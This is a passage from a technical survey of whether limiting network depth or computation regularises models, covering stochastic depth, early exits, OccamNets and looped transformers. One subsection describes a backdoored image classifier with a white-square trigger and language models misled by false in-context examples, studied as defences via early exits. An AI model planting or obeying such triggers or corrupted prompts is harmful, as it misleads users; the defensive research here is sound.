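Limiting computation during training can act as a regulariser even if the finished network uses all its layers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, trained residual networks while randomly skipping blocks of layers. A skipped block passes its input on unchanged. For each small batch of training images, the probability of using a block fell steadily with depth, from a high value for the first blocks to 50% for the last. A network with 54 blocks therefore used about 40 on average during training.

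At test time, all 54 blocks ran. Huang and colleagues multiplied each block's output by the probability that it had been active in training, so that later layers received signals of about the same strength as in training. Test error fell from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10 and from over 27% to 24.98% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, error was 21.78% without skipping and 21.98% with it. These results are consistent with a regulariser that helps most when data are scarce, although the ImageNet network also had a different design.

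Huang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that shorter networks pass a stronger training signal back to their early layers. The second is that randomly skipping blocks trains a huge number of overlapping networks, one for each combination of active blocks, and the full network approximates their average. Dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off individual units during training, works in a similar way.

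Skipping more blocks during training helped only up to a point. When the chance of using the last block was 20% instead of 50%, the network averaged about 32 blocks and trained 40% faster than an ordinary one, but only matched the ordinary network's test error. Testing a network with 40 blocks that are always active would show whether the benefit at 50% came from the shorter training path or from the randomness. In either case, the improvement did not come from using less computation on test images.

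These networks also lose less accuracy when an engineer removes blocks after training. In *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025) doubled the power efficiency of residual networks trained to tolerate missing blocks, while losing as little as 0.71% in accuracy. When they skipped 37 of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer network, the best and worst choices of blocks differed in accuracy by almost 50 points.

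### Early exits and fixed networks at equal average depth

Comparing early exits only with the full network leaves out the option of training a shallower network. Bałazy, McAuley and Tabor (2025) compared early exits with shallower networks in *A Deeper Look into the Limitations of Early-Exit Architectures*, starting from a pre-trained ResNet-50. They trained a separate network for each possible exit: one always stopped after the first block, another after the second, and so on. They then trained all the classifiers together in one early-exit network and compared it with the fixed network closest to its average depth.

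When each ImageNet picture had a single label, early exits were clearly more accurate at shallow average depths, but the advantage shrank in the last layers. This pattern makes sense if the benefit comes from giving difficult images more computation. An early-exit network that stops after two blocks on 80% of images and after twelve on the rest has an average depth of four. A fixed four-block network does the same average computation, but it has fewer parameters and can't use more than four blocks on any image.

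These results support the weak form of the hypothesis at shallow depths, but not the strong form, because the advantage of early exits faded as the average depth approached that of the full network. The two kinds of network also differed in their training losses, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the exit rule.

Bałazy and colleagues found that when an image could have several labels, early-exit networks performed only slightly differently from fixed networks, and were as likely to do worse as better. They suspected that a single exit point does not suit an image with several objects. A car in the foreground may be obvious after a few layers, while a partly hidden bicycle takes many more. To test this, they trained ten separate early-exit networks, each to detect one class of object. On the same image, the networks usually stopped at different layers.

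### Patience-based exit in BERT and ALBERT

In transformers, an exit rule based on agreement has worked better than one based on confidence. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) added a classifier after each layer of the language models BERT and ALBERT, and fine-tuned each model with the losses of all its classifiers. Their rule stops once the prediction has stayed the same for a set number of further layers, called the patience. With a patience of six, seven classifiers in a row have to agree, so every input passes through at least seven of the twelve layers.

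ALBERT is a useful test case because it is a looped network, so all the versions below have about 12 million parameters. These are average scores over eight language tasks, measured on the data that Zhou and colleagues used to develop the method:

| Version of ALBERT | Speed compared with the original | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | 1.00 | 84.4 |
| First 9 layers | 1.30 | 81.9 |
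| First 6 layers | 1.96 | 80.0 |
| Patience-based exit | 1.57 | 85.1 |

Patience-based exit also beat the full model on separate test data, scoring 80.9 to its 80.4, but always stopping after nine or six layers lowered the score. This drop counts against the strong form, although the shortened models were at a disadvantage because ALBERT was originally trained with all twelve layers.

The ordinary 12-layer model was trained without the extra losses, so those losses could explain some of the improvement. But Zhou and colleagues also varied the patience without changing the trained model. Accuracy peaked at a patience of six or seven and fell at higher settings, where more inputs reached the last layer, so the exit rule itself affected accuracy. On one task, error began to rise after the tenth layer even though the model became more confident.

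Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to an ensemble effect. Suppose five classifiers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All five are right 33% of the time and all five are wrong 0.03% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about once in a thousand cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that patience improves accuracy under assumptions of this kind. Internal classifiers in the same network share most of their computation, so they tend to make the same mistakes and the real benefit is smaller. A majority vote of all twelve classifiers would show how much of the gain is possible without stopping early.

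Confidence thresholds did worse than patience-based exit. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Shallow-Deep confidence rule scored 81.5%, compared with 85.1% for patience-based exit and 84.6% for full ALBERT. The confidence rule also used less computation, but Zhou and colleagues had searched for its most accurate threshold over a range of speeds that included the patience rule's.

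BERT has separate weights in each layer, and patience-based exit lowered its MNLI score from 84.5% to 83.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its middle layers were poorly suited to making predictions because its original training never connected them to an output layer. The accuracy gain therefore depended on the model, even with the same exit rule and kind of fine-tuning.

### Misleading signals that take effect late

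Stopping early helps most clearly on inputs that contain a misleading signal. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker creates during training. The network classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it labelled almost every image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time. Accuracy then fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the last layer. Stopping early with a confidence threshold of 0.8 raised the network's accuracy on these images to 84%.

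The main network's weights were frozen, so joint training can't explain this result. The white square resembles the hospital stamp in the first section, except that this network responds to it only in the later layers. An early exit would not help if the first layers could detect the stamp, which is a problem for OccamNets and other designs that use early exits to counter misleading correlations.

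Language models show a similar pattern when a prompt contains false examples. A user might show a model several film reviews with the wrong labels, then ask it to classify another review. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reports that Halawi and colleagues (2024) found accuracy on such prompts peaks at a middle layer and then falls. In the later layers, the false labels override previously correct answers. Halawi and colleagues proposed removing some of the later attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another.

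Wynn and colleagues found the same pattern on their own tasks, including eight classification tasks with versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. When the examples were false, early exit was more accurate than the full model on most of the datasets and over a wide range of confidence thresholds. They did not allow exits in the first half of the layers, because those layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

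When the examples were correct, the later layers helped by letting the model learn from them. On some tasks, a suitable threshold kept at least 95% of this benefit and still gave some protection from false examples. On others, more protection meant learning less from correct examples. Depth seems to control how strongly the model relies on its prompt, so whether limiting depth improves accuracy depends on whether the prompt is reliable.

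Another remedy is to ignore the examples. When no exit is confident enough, Wynn and colleagues' system answers from the full model without them. In a question-answering test, it did this for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. For the misleading passages where it did so, the full model without the passage did better than early exit on 71% of questions. In those cases, the error came from the passage and not from the amount of computation.

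### Early exit in newer language models

Recent studies of language models on ordinary prompts have mostly treated early exit as a way to save time. Early exit reduces the number of layers a model uses for each word, whereas cutting short its written reasoning reduces the number of words it generates. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 prompts from each of several benchmarks. Their exit rule was given the final layer's output in advance and stopped at an intermediate layer when that layer's word scores were similar enough to the final output. They looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than about five points of accuracy.

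Even with this advantage, the models could skip very little. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, skipped 4.7% of its layers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 2.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The newer Llama 3, with 8 billion, skipped 0.2% and 0.04%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was an exception to this trend, as it is more recent but skipped the most, at 7.3% and 4.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the general decline to training methods that leave fewer redundant layers. In Pythia, a model with published training snapshots, the middle layers became less similar to the last layer as training went on.

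These models had no additional training for early exits, and such training might have let them skip more layers. A better way of reading the intermediate layers may also help. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that obtains a more accurate prediction by carrying only the start token and a candidate answer forward from an intermediate layer. With an exit rule based on this method, models ran 1.15 times as fast on average at their most accurate settings, and 1.40 times as fast when the researchers accepted a loss of up to one percentage point in accuracy.

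Wei and colleagues' exit rule could not have revealed much destructive overthinking, because its target is the final layer's output. When an early answer is right and the final answer is wrong, the rule scores the early answer as a poor match and continues to later layers. To look for accuracy gains, researchers would need to choose exits by comparing intermediate answers with the correct ones on one set of questions, then test the rule on another.

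## OccamNets: early exits and misleading correlations

Stopping early helped Kaya and colleagues' backdoored network because only its later layers went wrong. A more common problem is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in use, like the hospital stamp on the X-rays. In *OccamNets*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) built an image classifier designed to resist spurious correlations by using no more layers than each image needs. This directly tests the weak form of the hypothesis, because the amount of computation varies from image to image.

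### Exits, gates and image regions

The main version, OccamResNet-18, adds an exit after each of the four blocks of layers in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Each exit divides the image into a grid of cells, scores every class in every cell, and averages the scores over the cells to get a prediction. Each exit also has a gate, a small network that estimates the probability that the exit's prediction is correct. The exit after block 1 is used only in training. In use, the network stops at the first later exit whose gate outputs at least 0.5, or after block 4 if none does.

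A gate's training target is 1 when its exit classifies a training image correctly and 0 when it doesn't. If an exit classified every training image correctly, its gate would learn to let every image exit there, so the gate's training stops once the exit reaches a set accuracy.

The gates also determine how much each image counts in training the next exit. The weight is 1.1 minus the previous gate's output, so an image that scored 0.9 gets a weight of 0.2 and one that scored 0.1 gets a weight of 1. Later exits therefore give more weight to images that were hard for earlier exits. The exit after block 1 instead favours images it already classifies well. It weights each image by the cube of the probability it gives the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.73 and 0.3 gives 0.03. This exaggerates its reliance on easy features, so that its gate identifies the images where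 those features fail.

OccamNets are also biased towards using fewer regions of the image. At each exit, if a cell gives the correct class a below-average score, a penalty pushes it towards equal probabilities for every class. If a bird fills a few cells, the cells showing only background should end up favouring no class.

The training loss has no term that penalises depth, such as a ponder cost. Every training image runs through all four blocks. The gates' own errors do not change the main network's weights, so the gates can affect those weights only by changing how much each image counts in training.

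### Accuracy on biased images

Shrestha and colleagues used three datasets. In Biased MNIST, the task is to recognise a handwritten digit. Six other features each match the digit in 95% of training images: its size, its colour, the background texture, the texture's colour, a nearby letter and the letter's colour. Most 1s are red, for example. In the test images, the features match the digit only by chance. COCO-on-Places puts objects on backgrounds, and most buses appear in front of balloons in training but not in the test. In BAR, the training images show people performing six actions in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test images show the same actions in other places, such as snowy slopes.

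These are average accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Test | Standard ResNet-18 | OccamResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 36.8% ± 0.7 | 65.0% ± 1.0 |
| COCO-on-Places | 35.6% ± 1.0 | 43.4% ± 1.0 |
| BAR | 51.3% ± 1.9 | 52.6% ± 1.9 |

The gain on Biased MNIST is very large, but the gain on BAR is smaller than the spread between runs. The strongest competing method, which sorts training images into groups that follow or break the misleading pattern, scored 48.6%, 42.7% and 53.6%.

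OccamNets did not improve ordinary generalisation. On COCO-on-Places images with the same kinds of backgrounds as in training, OccamResNet-18 scored 84.0% and ResNet-18 scored 84.9%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the correct label was among the top five guesses 92.1% of the time for OccamResNet-18 and 92.6% for ResNet-18. The advantage of OccamNets on Biased MNIST depended on a strong bias. When the misleading features matched 75% of training digits instead of 95%, all the methods did about equally well.

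Shrestha and colleagues also found gains on Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places when they modified two other standard classifiers, EfficientNet-B2 and MobileNet-v3. No other group appears to have published a replication by late 2026.

### Running every image to the last exit

The most important control for the hypothesis is in the appendix to *OccamNets*, which reports each exit's accuracy on all the test images, as well as the share of images that left at that exit.

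| | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images leaving after block 2 | 59.8% | 36.5% | 23.7% |
| Images leaving after block 3 | 26.9% | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Images leaving after block 4 | 13.3% | 49.6% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy if all leave after block 2 | 65.1% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy if all leave after block 3 | 65.5% | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy if all leave after block 4 | 65.5% | 41.4% | 52.5% |
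| Accuracy with the gates | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |

The results would support the weak form only if the gates beat the best fixed exit. Their accuracy was 0.5 points lower on Biased MNIST, the same on COCO-on-Places and 0.1 points higher on BAR. The gates reduced computation with almost no loss of accuracy but did not make the network more robust.

On Biased MNIST, the network scored 65.5% with no early exits, nearly 29 points more than ResNet-18. At full depth it uses 2.11 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, more than ResNet-18's 1.82 billion. The improvement must therefore come from how the network was trained.

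A change to the gates' training supports the same conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues adjusted how the loss balances correct and incorrect predictions, which cut the share of Biased MNIST images exiting after block 2 from 59.8% to 8.8%. In single runs, accuracy on Biased MNIST was 65.0% with the usual setting and 64.2% with the adjusted one, and accuracy on COCO-on-Places was 44.1% and 44.0%.

The COCO-on-Places results offer some support for the strong form, since accuracy was 2 points higher when every image stopped after block 3 than when all four blocks ran. The published figures imply that the network was right on about 37% of the images that left early, whereas its last exit would have been right on about 33% of them. This looks like mild overthinking, but the test set has only 900 images. On BAR, stopping every image after block 2 lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

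### What the ablations removed

Shrestha and colleagues also trained versions of OccamResNet-18 with one part missing or changed:

| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Full OccamResNet-18 | 65.0% | 43.4% |
| Equal loss weights for all images | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| No penalty on image regions | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Only one exit, after block 4 | 35.9% | 35.0% |

They conclude from the last row that having several exits is critical. But removing the earlier exits also removes their losses, and in the control above the network keeps its accuracy when no image uses those exits. The extra losses are therefore a better explanation than early stopping. The branch in the Inception classifier had a similar but much smaller effect.

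The region penalty accounts for more than half of the difference between the one-exit version and the full design on Biased MNIST, and for three quarters of it on COCO-on-Places. The penalty seems to work only with the extra exits, since the one-exit version did no better than an ordinary ResNet-18, though it presumably kept the penalty on its exit.

With equal loss weights, the gates don't influence the main network's training, yet accuracy on Biased MNIST rose slightly. Giving hard images more weight added 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places, but this is a change to the training loss that engineers can also make in a network that always runs to full depth.

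A smaller parameter count does not explain the results either. OccamResNet-18 has 8 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 12 million. When Shrestha and colleagues widened OccamResNet-18 to 12 million, its accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets, to 65.9%, 43.8% and 53.5%.

For each feature of Biased MNIST, the table gives accuracy on images where the feature matches the digit as it did in training, minus accuracy on images where it doesn't. A large gap means the network relies on the feature, so the gaps help to show what the training changed.

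| Misleading feature | Gap for ResNet-18 | Gap for OccamResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby letter | 11 points | 0 points |
| Background texture | 44 points | 19 points |
| Digit colour | 46 points | 35 points |
| Digit size | 56 points | 33 points |

OccamResNet-18 did not use the letters at all and relied much less on the background, both of which lie outside the digit, but it still relied heavily on the digit's own colour and size. One would expect this from a penalty on image regions. A preference for shallow computation would do little to stop the network from using colour, which is very quick to detect.

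Shrestha and colleagues argue that the most complex rule for this task would use every feature, while a simple one would use only the digit's shape. A rule that uses only colour is simpler still and would be right on 95% of the training images. As with Hubinger's colliding spheres, the quickest rule that fits most of the training data can be the wrong one.

### Misleading features in early layers

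The gates in OccamNets were themselves vulnerable to misleading backgrounds. On the COCO-on-Places test, the exit after block 2 classified 42% of all images correctly, but only 31% of the images that left there. In one run with backgrounds that matched the training pattern, 55% of images left at this exit, and 95% of those were classified correctly. When the backgrounds were entirely new, only 13% of images left there. A familiar background probably raised the gate's output whether or not it belonged with the object.

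Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, found a similar problem in ordinary classifiers. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which about 95% of training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. After training a ResNet-18 for one pass through the data, they trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer. The classifiers on early layers mislabelled nearly every bird on the wrong background, and were more confident in those errors than in their other errors. The classifier on the last layer mislabelled far fewer of these birds. An exit rule based on confidence would therefore tend to stop early on the images that need more computation.

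Tiwari and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger one, giving more weight to images for which an early layer's prediction was confident but wrong. On the group of birds with the lowest accuracy, the small network scored 89.8%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary imitation. Using predictions from the earliest layers worked best.

Stopping training early carries a similar risk. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove that early in training, a network's output can separate examples with a misleading feature from those without it. If the feature is clear enough, it almost entirely determines the network's output on most examples.

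### Preventing early answers

*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) takes the opposite approach to OccamNets and trains the early layers so that the label is hard to predict from their features. The method alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small extra classifier, attached partway through the network, to predict the label from the features there. Then it freezes this classifier and changes the layers below it until the classifier's predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so the later layers have to use other features.

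This raised accuracy on BAR from 35.3% to 65.8%, even though no images that broke the misleading pattern were used to choose settings. The score is not comparable with the OccamNet result because the two groups prepared their networks differently. Accuracy also rose from 24.9% to 40.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard classifiers get them wrong, and from 90.8% to 97.8% on ordinary test images from nine groups of ImageNet classes. Removing quick answers therefore improved both kinds of generalisation, although the method also adds a loss term and a second network.

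A more controlled test gave weaker results. Tiwari and Shenoy paired each handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, so that either was enough to predict the label. They chose the method's settings to favour the vehicle. The trained network stopped relying on the digit, but when the vehicle was the only useful clue, it was only 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature is sometimes the best one to use, so they decide how much to erase, if anything, by measuring accuracy on held-out images.

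### When the wanted feature is quicker to compute

A depth limit favours the right feature if the network can compute it in fewer layers than the misleading one. Murali, Puli and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) using prediction depth. At each layer, they classified an image by comparing it with the training images whose outputs at that layer were most similar. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this classification no longer changes.

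They then joined pairs of images, one above the other. Both images predicted the label perfectly in training, but the model was meant to use only the lower one. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the upper image and measured accuracy. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

| Misleading upper image | Wanted lower image | Accuracy with the upper image blank |
|---|---|---|
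| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one class marked by a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

The network relied on the misleading image when it took fewer layers to classify, and ignored it when it took more. In two of the three cases where it took fewer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. All six networks scored about 99% or more on ordinary test images, so those scores did not show which networks relied on the misleading image.

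Murali and colleagues did not limit depth, but their results suggest that a limit would help least when the misleading feature is quicker to compute than the wanted one, which is when the problem is worst. Tightening the limit would then exclude the wanted feature first. A limit could exclude a misleading feature that is slower to compute, but networks already learn to ignore such features in ordinary training. A backdoor is different because the attacker gives the wrong label to training images that carry the white square. The wanted feature can't explain those labels, so the network has to learn the square even if detecting it takes more layers.

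The ranking of features also depends on the network's design. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch appears in the left corner of images of even digits and the right corner of images of odd ones. An ordinary fully connected network learns to depend on the patch's position, but a network that processes small regions of the image separately and ignores their positions cannot use this clue.

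### Shallow networks and early exits

Experiments that compare whole networks of different depths give more support to limiting depth. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with one feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. The best possible classifier would rely mainly on the more reliable feature. On the same data, deeper networks relied more on the stronger signal than shallower ones did, and purely linear models showed little of this bias. Adding layers also added parameters and operations, so the experiment cannot show whether depth, parameters or operations caused the change.

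Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, controlled for parameter count. They trained a deep branch and a shallow branch together, adding their outputs before a shared final layer. On images with a misleading type of corruption, such as blur or snow, the deep branch learned the corruption and the shallow one learned more about the object. When the corruption pointed to the wrong class, the deep branch classified 2% to 3.5% of images correctly and the shallow one 29% to 39%. This pattern held whether the shallow branch had fewer parameters than the deep one, about as many, or more. When the branches were equally deep, the one that learned the misleading feature varied from run to run.

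They explain this using the low-rank bias of deep networks. A colour or a type of corruption varies in fewer independent directions than an object's shape, so it is more likely to remain after many layers.

This result and the finding that early layers carry the misleading feature come from different comparisons, so they need not conflict. An early layer of a deep network passes its output to later layers, which may still extract the wanted feature from it. A shallow network makes its final prediction at that depth, so training adapts all its layers to that purpose. An early exit could behave like either, depending on whether its loss changes the layers below it.

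The result also depends on training the branches together. Once the deep branch has used the misleading feature to lower the shared loss, the shallow branch can lower it more by learning something else. Networks trained alone learned colour quickly whether they had three layers or five, although the digit was easier to read from the three-layer network. The trend with depth was also not always steady. After 200 training steps, a simple classifier could identify the object with 19% accuracy from an 8-layer network, 24% from a 32-layer one and 13% from a 50-layer one.

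Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues use the shallow branch to help train another deep network. They do not use it as the final classifier, because it may be too shallow to capture the wanted feature well. Limited depth helps to identify that feature during training, but the finished network uses as much depth as before.

### Compressed networks and rare groups

Other ways of shrinking a network can also harm its performance on rare cases. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images, and blonde women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights during training lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the rate at which the network wrongly labelled people as blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

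These are relative changes, and the rate for men rose only from 0.9% to about 1.4%. For the opposite error, the share of blond people the network missed rose from 63% to about 68% among men and from 19% to about 27% among women. Total errors grew by about a quarter for both sexes. Compression clearly affected some groups more than others, but which group it affected more depends on the kind of error.

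Later studies suggest that the method of compression matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that removing up to 90% of an image classifier's weights may add no bias if the pruning is careful and followed by extra training, though bias appears when more weights are removed. In a small two-dimensional example, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) found that a randomly pruned network depended less on the misleading feature than the full network did.

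Shrestha and colleagues respond to Hooker's findings by saying that compression does not test depth. This is fair, because pruning removes weights and the operations that use them but leaves the number of layers the same. They also suggest that robustness comes from using only the capacity each example needs. But in their control, the network was about as robust on Biased MNIST and BAR when every image ran through all the layers.

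## Looped and sparse language models: varying parameters and computation separately

Looped models and mixtures of experts allow a cleaner test than shrinking a whole network, because adding passes to a looped model changes only the computation, and adding experts to a mixture changes little except the number of weights. If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, a looped model should get worse at predicting new text as the number of passes rises.

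The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes a loop's unique depth, the number of distinct layers in it, from its effective depth, the number of layers it runs. A loop of four layers applied six times has a unique depth of 4 and an effective depth of 24. Researchers can compare it with a 4-layer model, which has the same number of weights, and with a 24-layer model, which performs the same amount of computation.

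Most language models train on each passage of text only about once. The training loss is then measured mostly on text the model has not seen before, so there is almost no generalisation gap between training loss and held-out loss. A design that lowers held-out loss under these conditions does so mainly by fitting text better, not by preventing memorisation. Experiments with repeated text are therefore a better test of whether limiting computation works as a regulariser, as they were for weight decay.

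### Equal weights and equal computation

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, first tested small transformers on three artificial tasks: adding as many as 32 three-digit numbers, following a chain of 32 links through a sequence of letters, and solving arithmetic problems written in symbols.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | As many distinct layers |
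|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100.0% |
| Following 32 links | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% |
| Arithmetic problems | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% |

The one-layer models in each row have the same number of weights, so the large gains between them come from computation alone. Adding weights helped very little. Memorisation was of little use, since the arithmetic task alone has over 7 billion solution templates.

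The researchers then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text dataset. They measured perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) on held-out text, and accuracy on several kinds of task. Closed-book questions require facts that the model must have stored, while open-book questions come with a passage to consult. Reasoning primitives are short artificial puzzles that stored facts don't help solve.

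| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

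More passes improved every score when the weights were held fixed, which contradicts the strong form. At fixed computation, sharing weights worsened perplexity and closed-book accuracy, but both looped models in the table beat the 24-layer model on reasoning primitives.

Saunshi and colleagues summarise these results as the percentage of the gap between the small model and the 24-layer model that looping closes. Looping the 4-layer model closed 48% of the gap in perplexity, 52% on closed-book questions, 61% on open-book questions, 77% on maths problems and 133% on reasoning primitives. Recalling stored facts seems to depend mostly on the number of weights, while reasoning seems to depend mostly on depth.

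Other work on memory fits this pattern. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models can store about two bits of information per parameter and a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that looping does not increase this capacity. A model with 400 million parameters could therefore store about 800 million bits, whether it runs its layers once or four times.

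The placement of the loop also matters. When Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle layers of a model with 12 distinct layers, it scored 56.5% on reasoning primitives and 11.0% on closed-book questions, nearly matching the closed-book score of the model with 24 distinct layers.

Comparing models at equal fit is more informative about generalisation. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy against its perplexity throughout training. At the same perplexity, a model that ran 12 layers twice did about as well on closed-book questions as one that ran 12 layers once, and better on open-book questions and maths problems. The model that used more computation was therefore better at tasks unlike plain text prediction, even though both models predicted text equally well.

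This fits the finding by Abnar, Shah and colleagues that mixtures of experts with fewer active parameters are worse at reading comprehension. Mixtures of experts lower the ratio of computation to weights, whereas loops raise it and have the opposite effect on questions about a passage.

Saunshi and colleagues also ran a 4-layer block up to 12 times. Accuracy kept rising throughout this range, by about the same amount each time the effective depth doubled. On reasoning primitives, doubling the depth by looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as doubling it by adding new layers.

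### Making separate layers resemble a loop

Looped models reason well but store fewer facts, so Saunshi and colleagues tried to use a regulariser to gain the reasoning benefit without losing facts. They divided a 24-layer model into blocks, for example six blocks of four layers. Each layer kept its own weights, but they added a penalty to the training loss that fell as the weights in matching layers of neighbouring blocks became more alike. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. With a strong penalty, the similarity reached about 0.98 or higher by the end of training.

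| Penalty | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| Weak, blocks of 4 | 7.41 | 11.2% | 34.8% | 31.6% | 42.5% |
| Strong, blocks of 4 | 7.38 | 12.5% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 57.2% |
| Strong, blocks of 12 | 7.51 | 10.1% | 34.1% | 32.3% | 50.7% |

The best setting raised accuracy on maths problems by 7 points and on reasoning primitives by almost 10, with no loss in perplexity. Some of this gain may be chance, because the table has one score per setting, and the weak penalty lowered the score on reasoning primitives while the strong one raised it.

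If the gains are real, they did not come from less computation, because all these models run 24 layers on every token. The penalty restricts how much the layers can differ, so it is closer to a limit on parameters. The gains were on tasks that differ from the training data. The penalty left perplexity on held-out text almost unchanged, so it did not work by reducing overfitting to the training text.

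### What an extra pass is worth

A second pass through the same layers lowers perplexity, but by less than new layers would. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the difference in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* by training 116 language models in which every token passes through 20 layers, counting repeats. In the looped models, the first two and last two layers run once. The other 16 passes come from a shared block of eight layers run twice, four layers run four times, or two layers run eight times. At the same width, all the models perform nearly the same number of operations per token, but the number of distinct layers falls from 20 in the unlooped models to 12, 8 or 6.

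They fitted one formula to the held-out loss of all 116 models:

loss = E + A × (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. N₁ is the number of weights in layers that run once, N₂ is the number in the shared block, r is the number of passes, and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines E, A, B and the exponents. Running a block four times is as good as having four separate blocks if φ is 1, and no better than running it once if φ is 0. The strong form predicts that extra passes worsen performance on new text, which implies a negative φ.

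The best fit was φ = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53). Running a block four times is therefore equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46), and running it eight times is equivalent to having about 2.6.

An ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. The looped model of the same width with four passes has eight distinct layers, which hold 400 million parameters. A small extra layer, which feeds the output of the opening layers back in at each pass, brings the total to about 410 million. Four of the eight layers run once, and the other four count 1.9 times each, so the looped model is equivalent to an ordinary model with about 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters.

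The looped model thus predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters. But it runs 20 layers on every token, so training it takes as much compute as training the model with 1 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of training compute, the ordinary model does better. When each design had the best size for its compute budget, loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two passes than with one, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. An increase of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10%.

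The comparison with the same eight layers run once is more relevant to regularisation. According to the formula, the 12 extra layer runs are equivalent to about 180 million additional parameters, so more computation at a fixed parameter count lowers held-out loss. This conclusion depends on the formula, because Schwethelm and colleagues never ran a block of the same size with different numbers of passes. The formula also treats every training token alike, so it cannot represent overfitting to repeated text.

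The value of φ depends on the design. Adjusting the weights using the error signal from only the last half of the passes lowered φ to 0.38. Held-out loss still improved, because this method saved about 30% of the training computation per token and the researchers used the saving to train on more text. Someone comparing models at equal training computation could easily have attributed this gain to the loop. Giving the loop two parallel streams of information between passes raised φ to 0.65.

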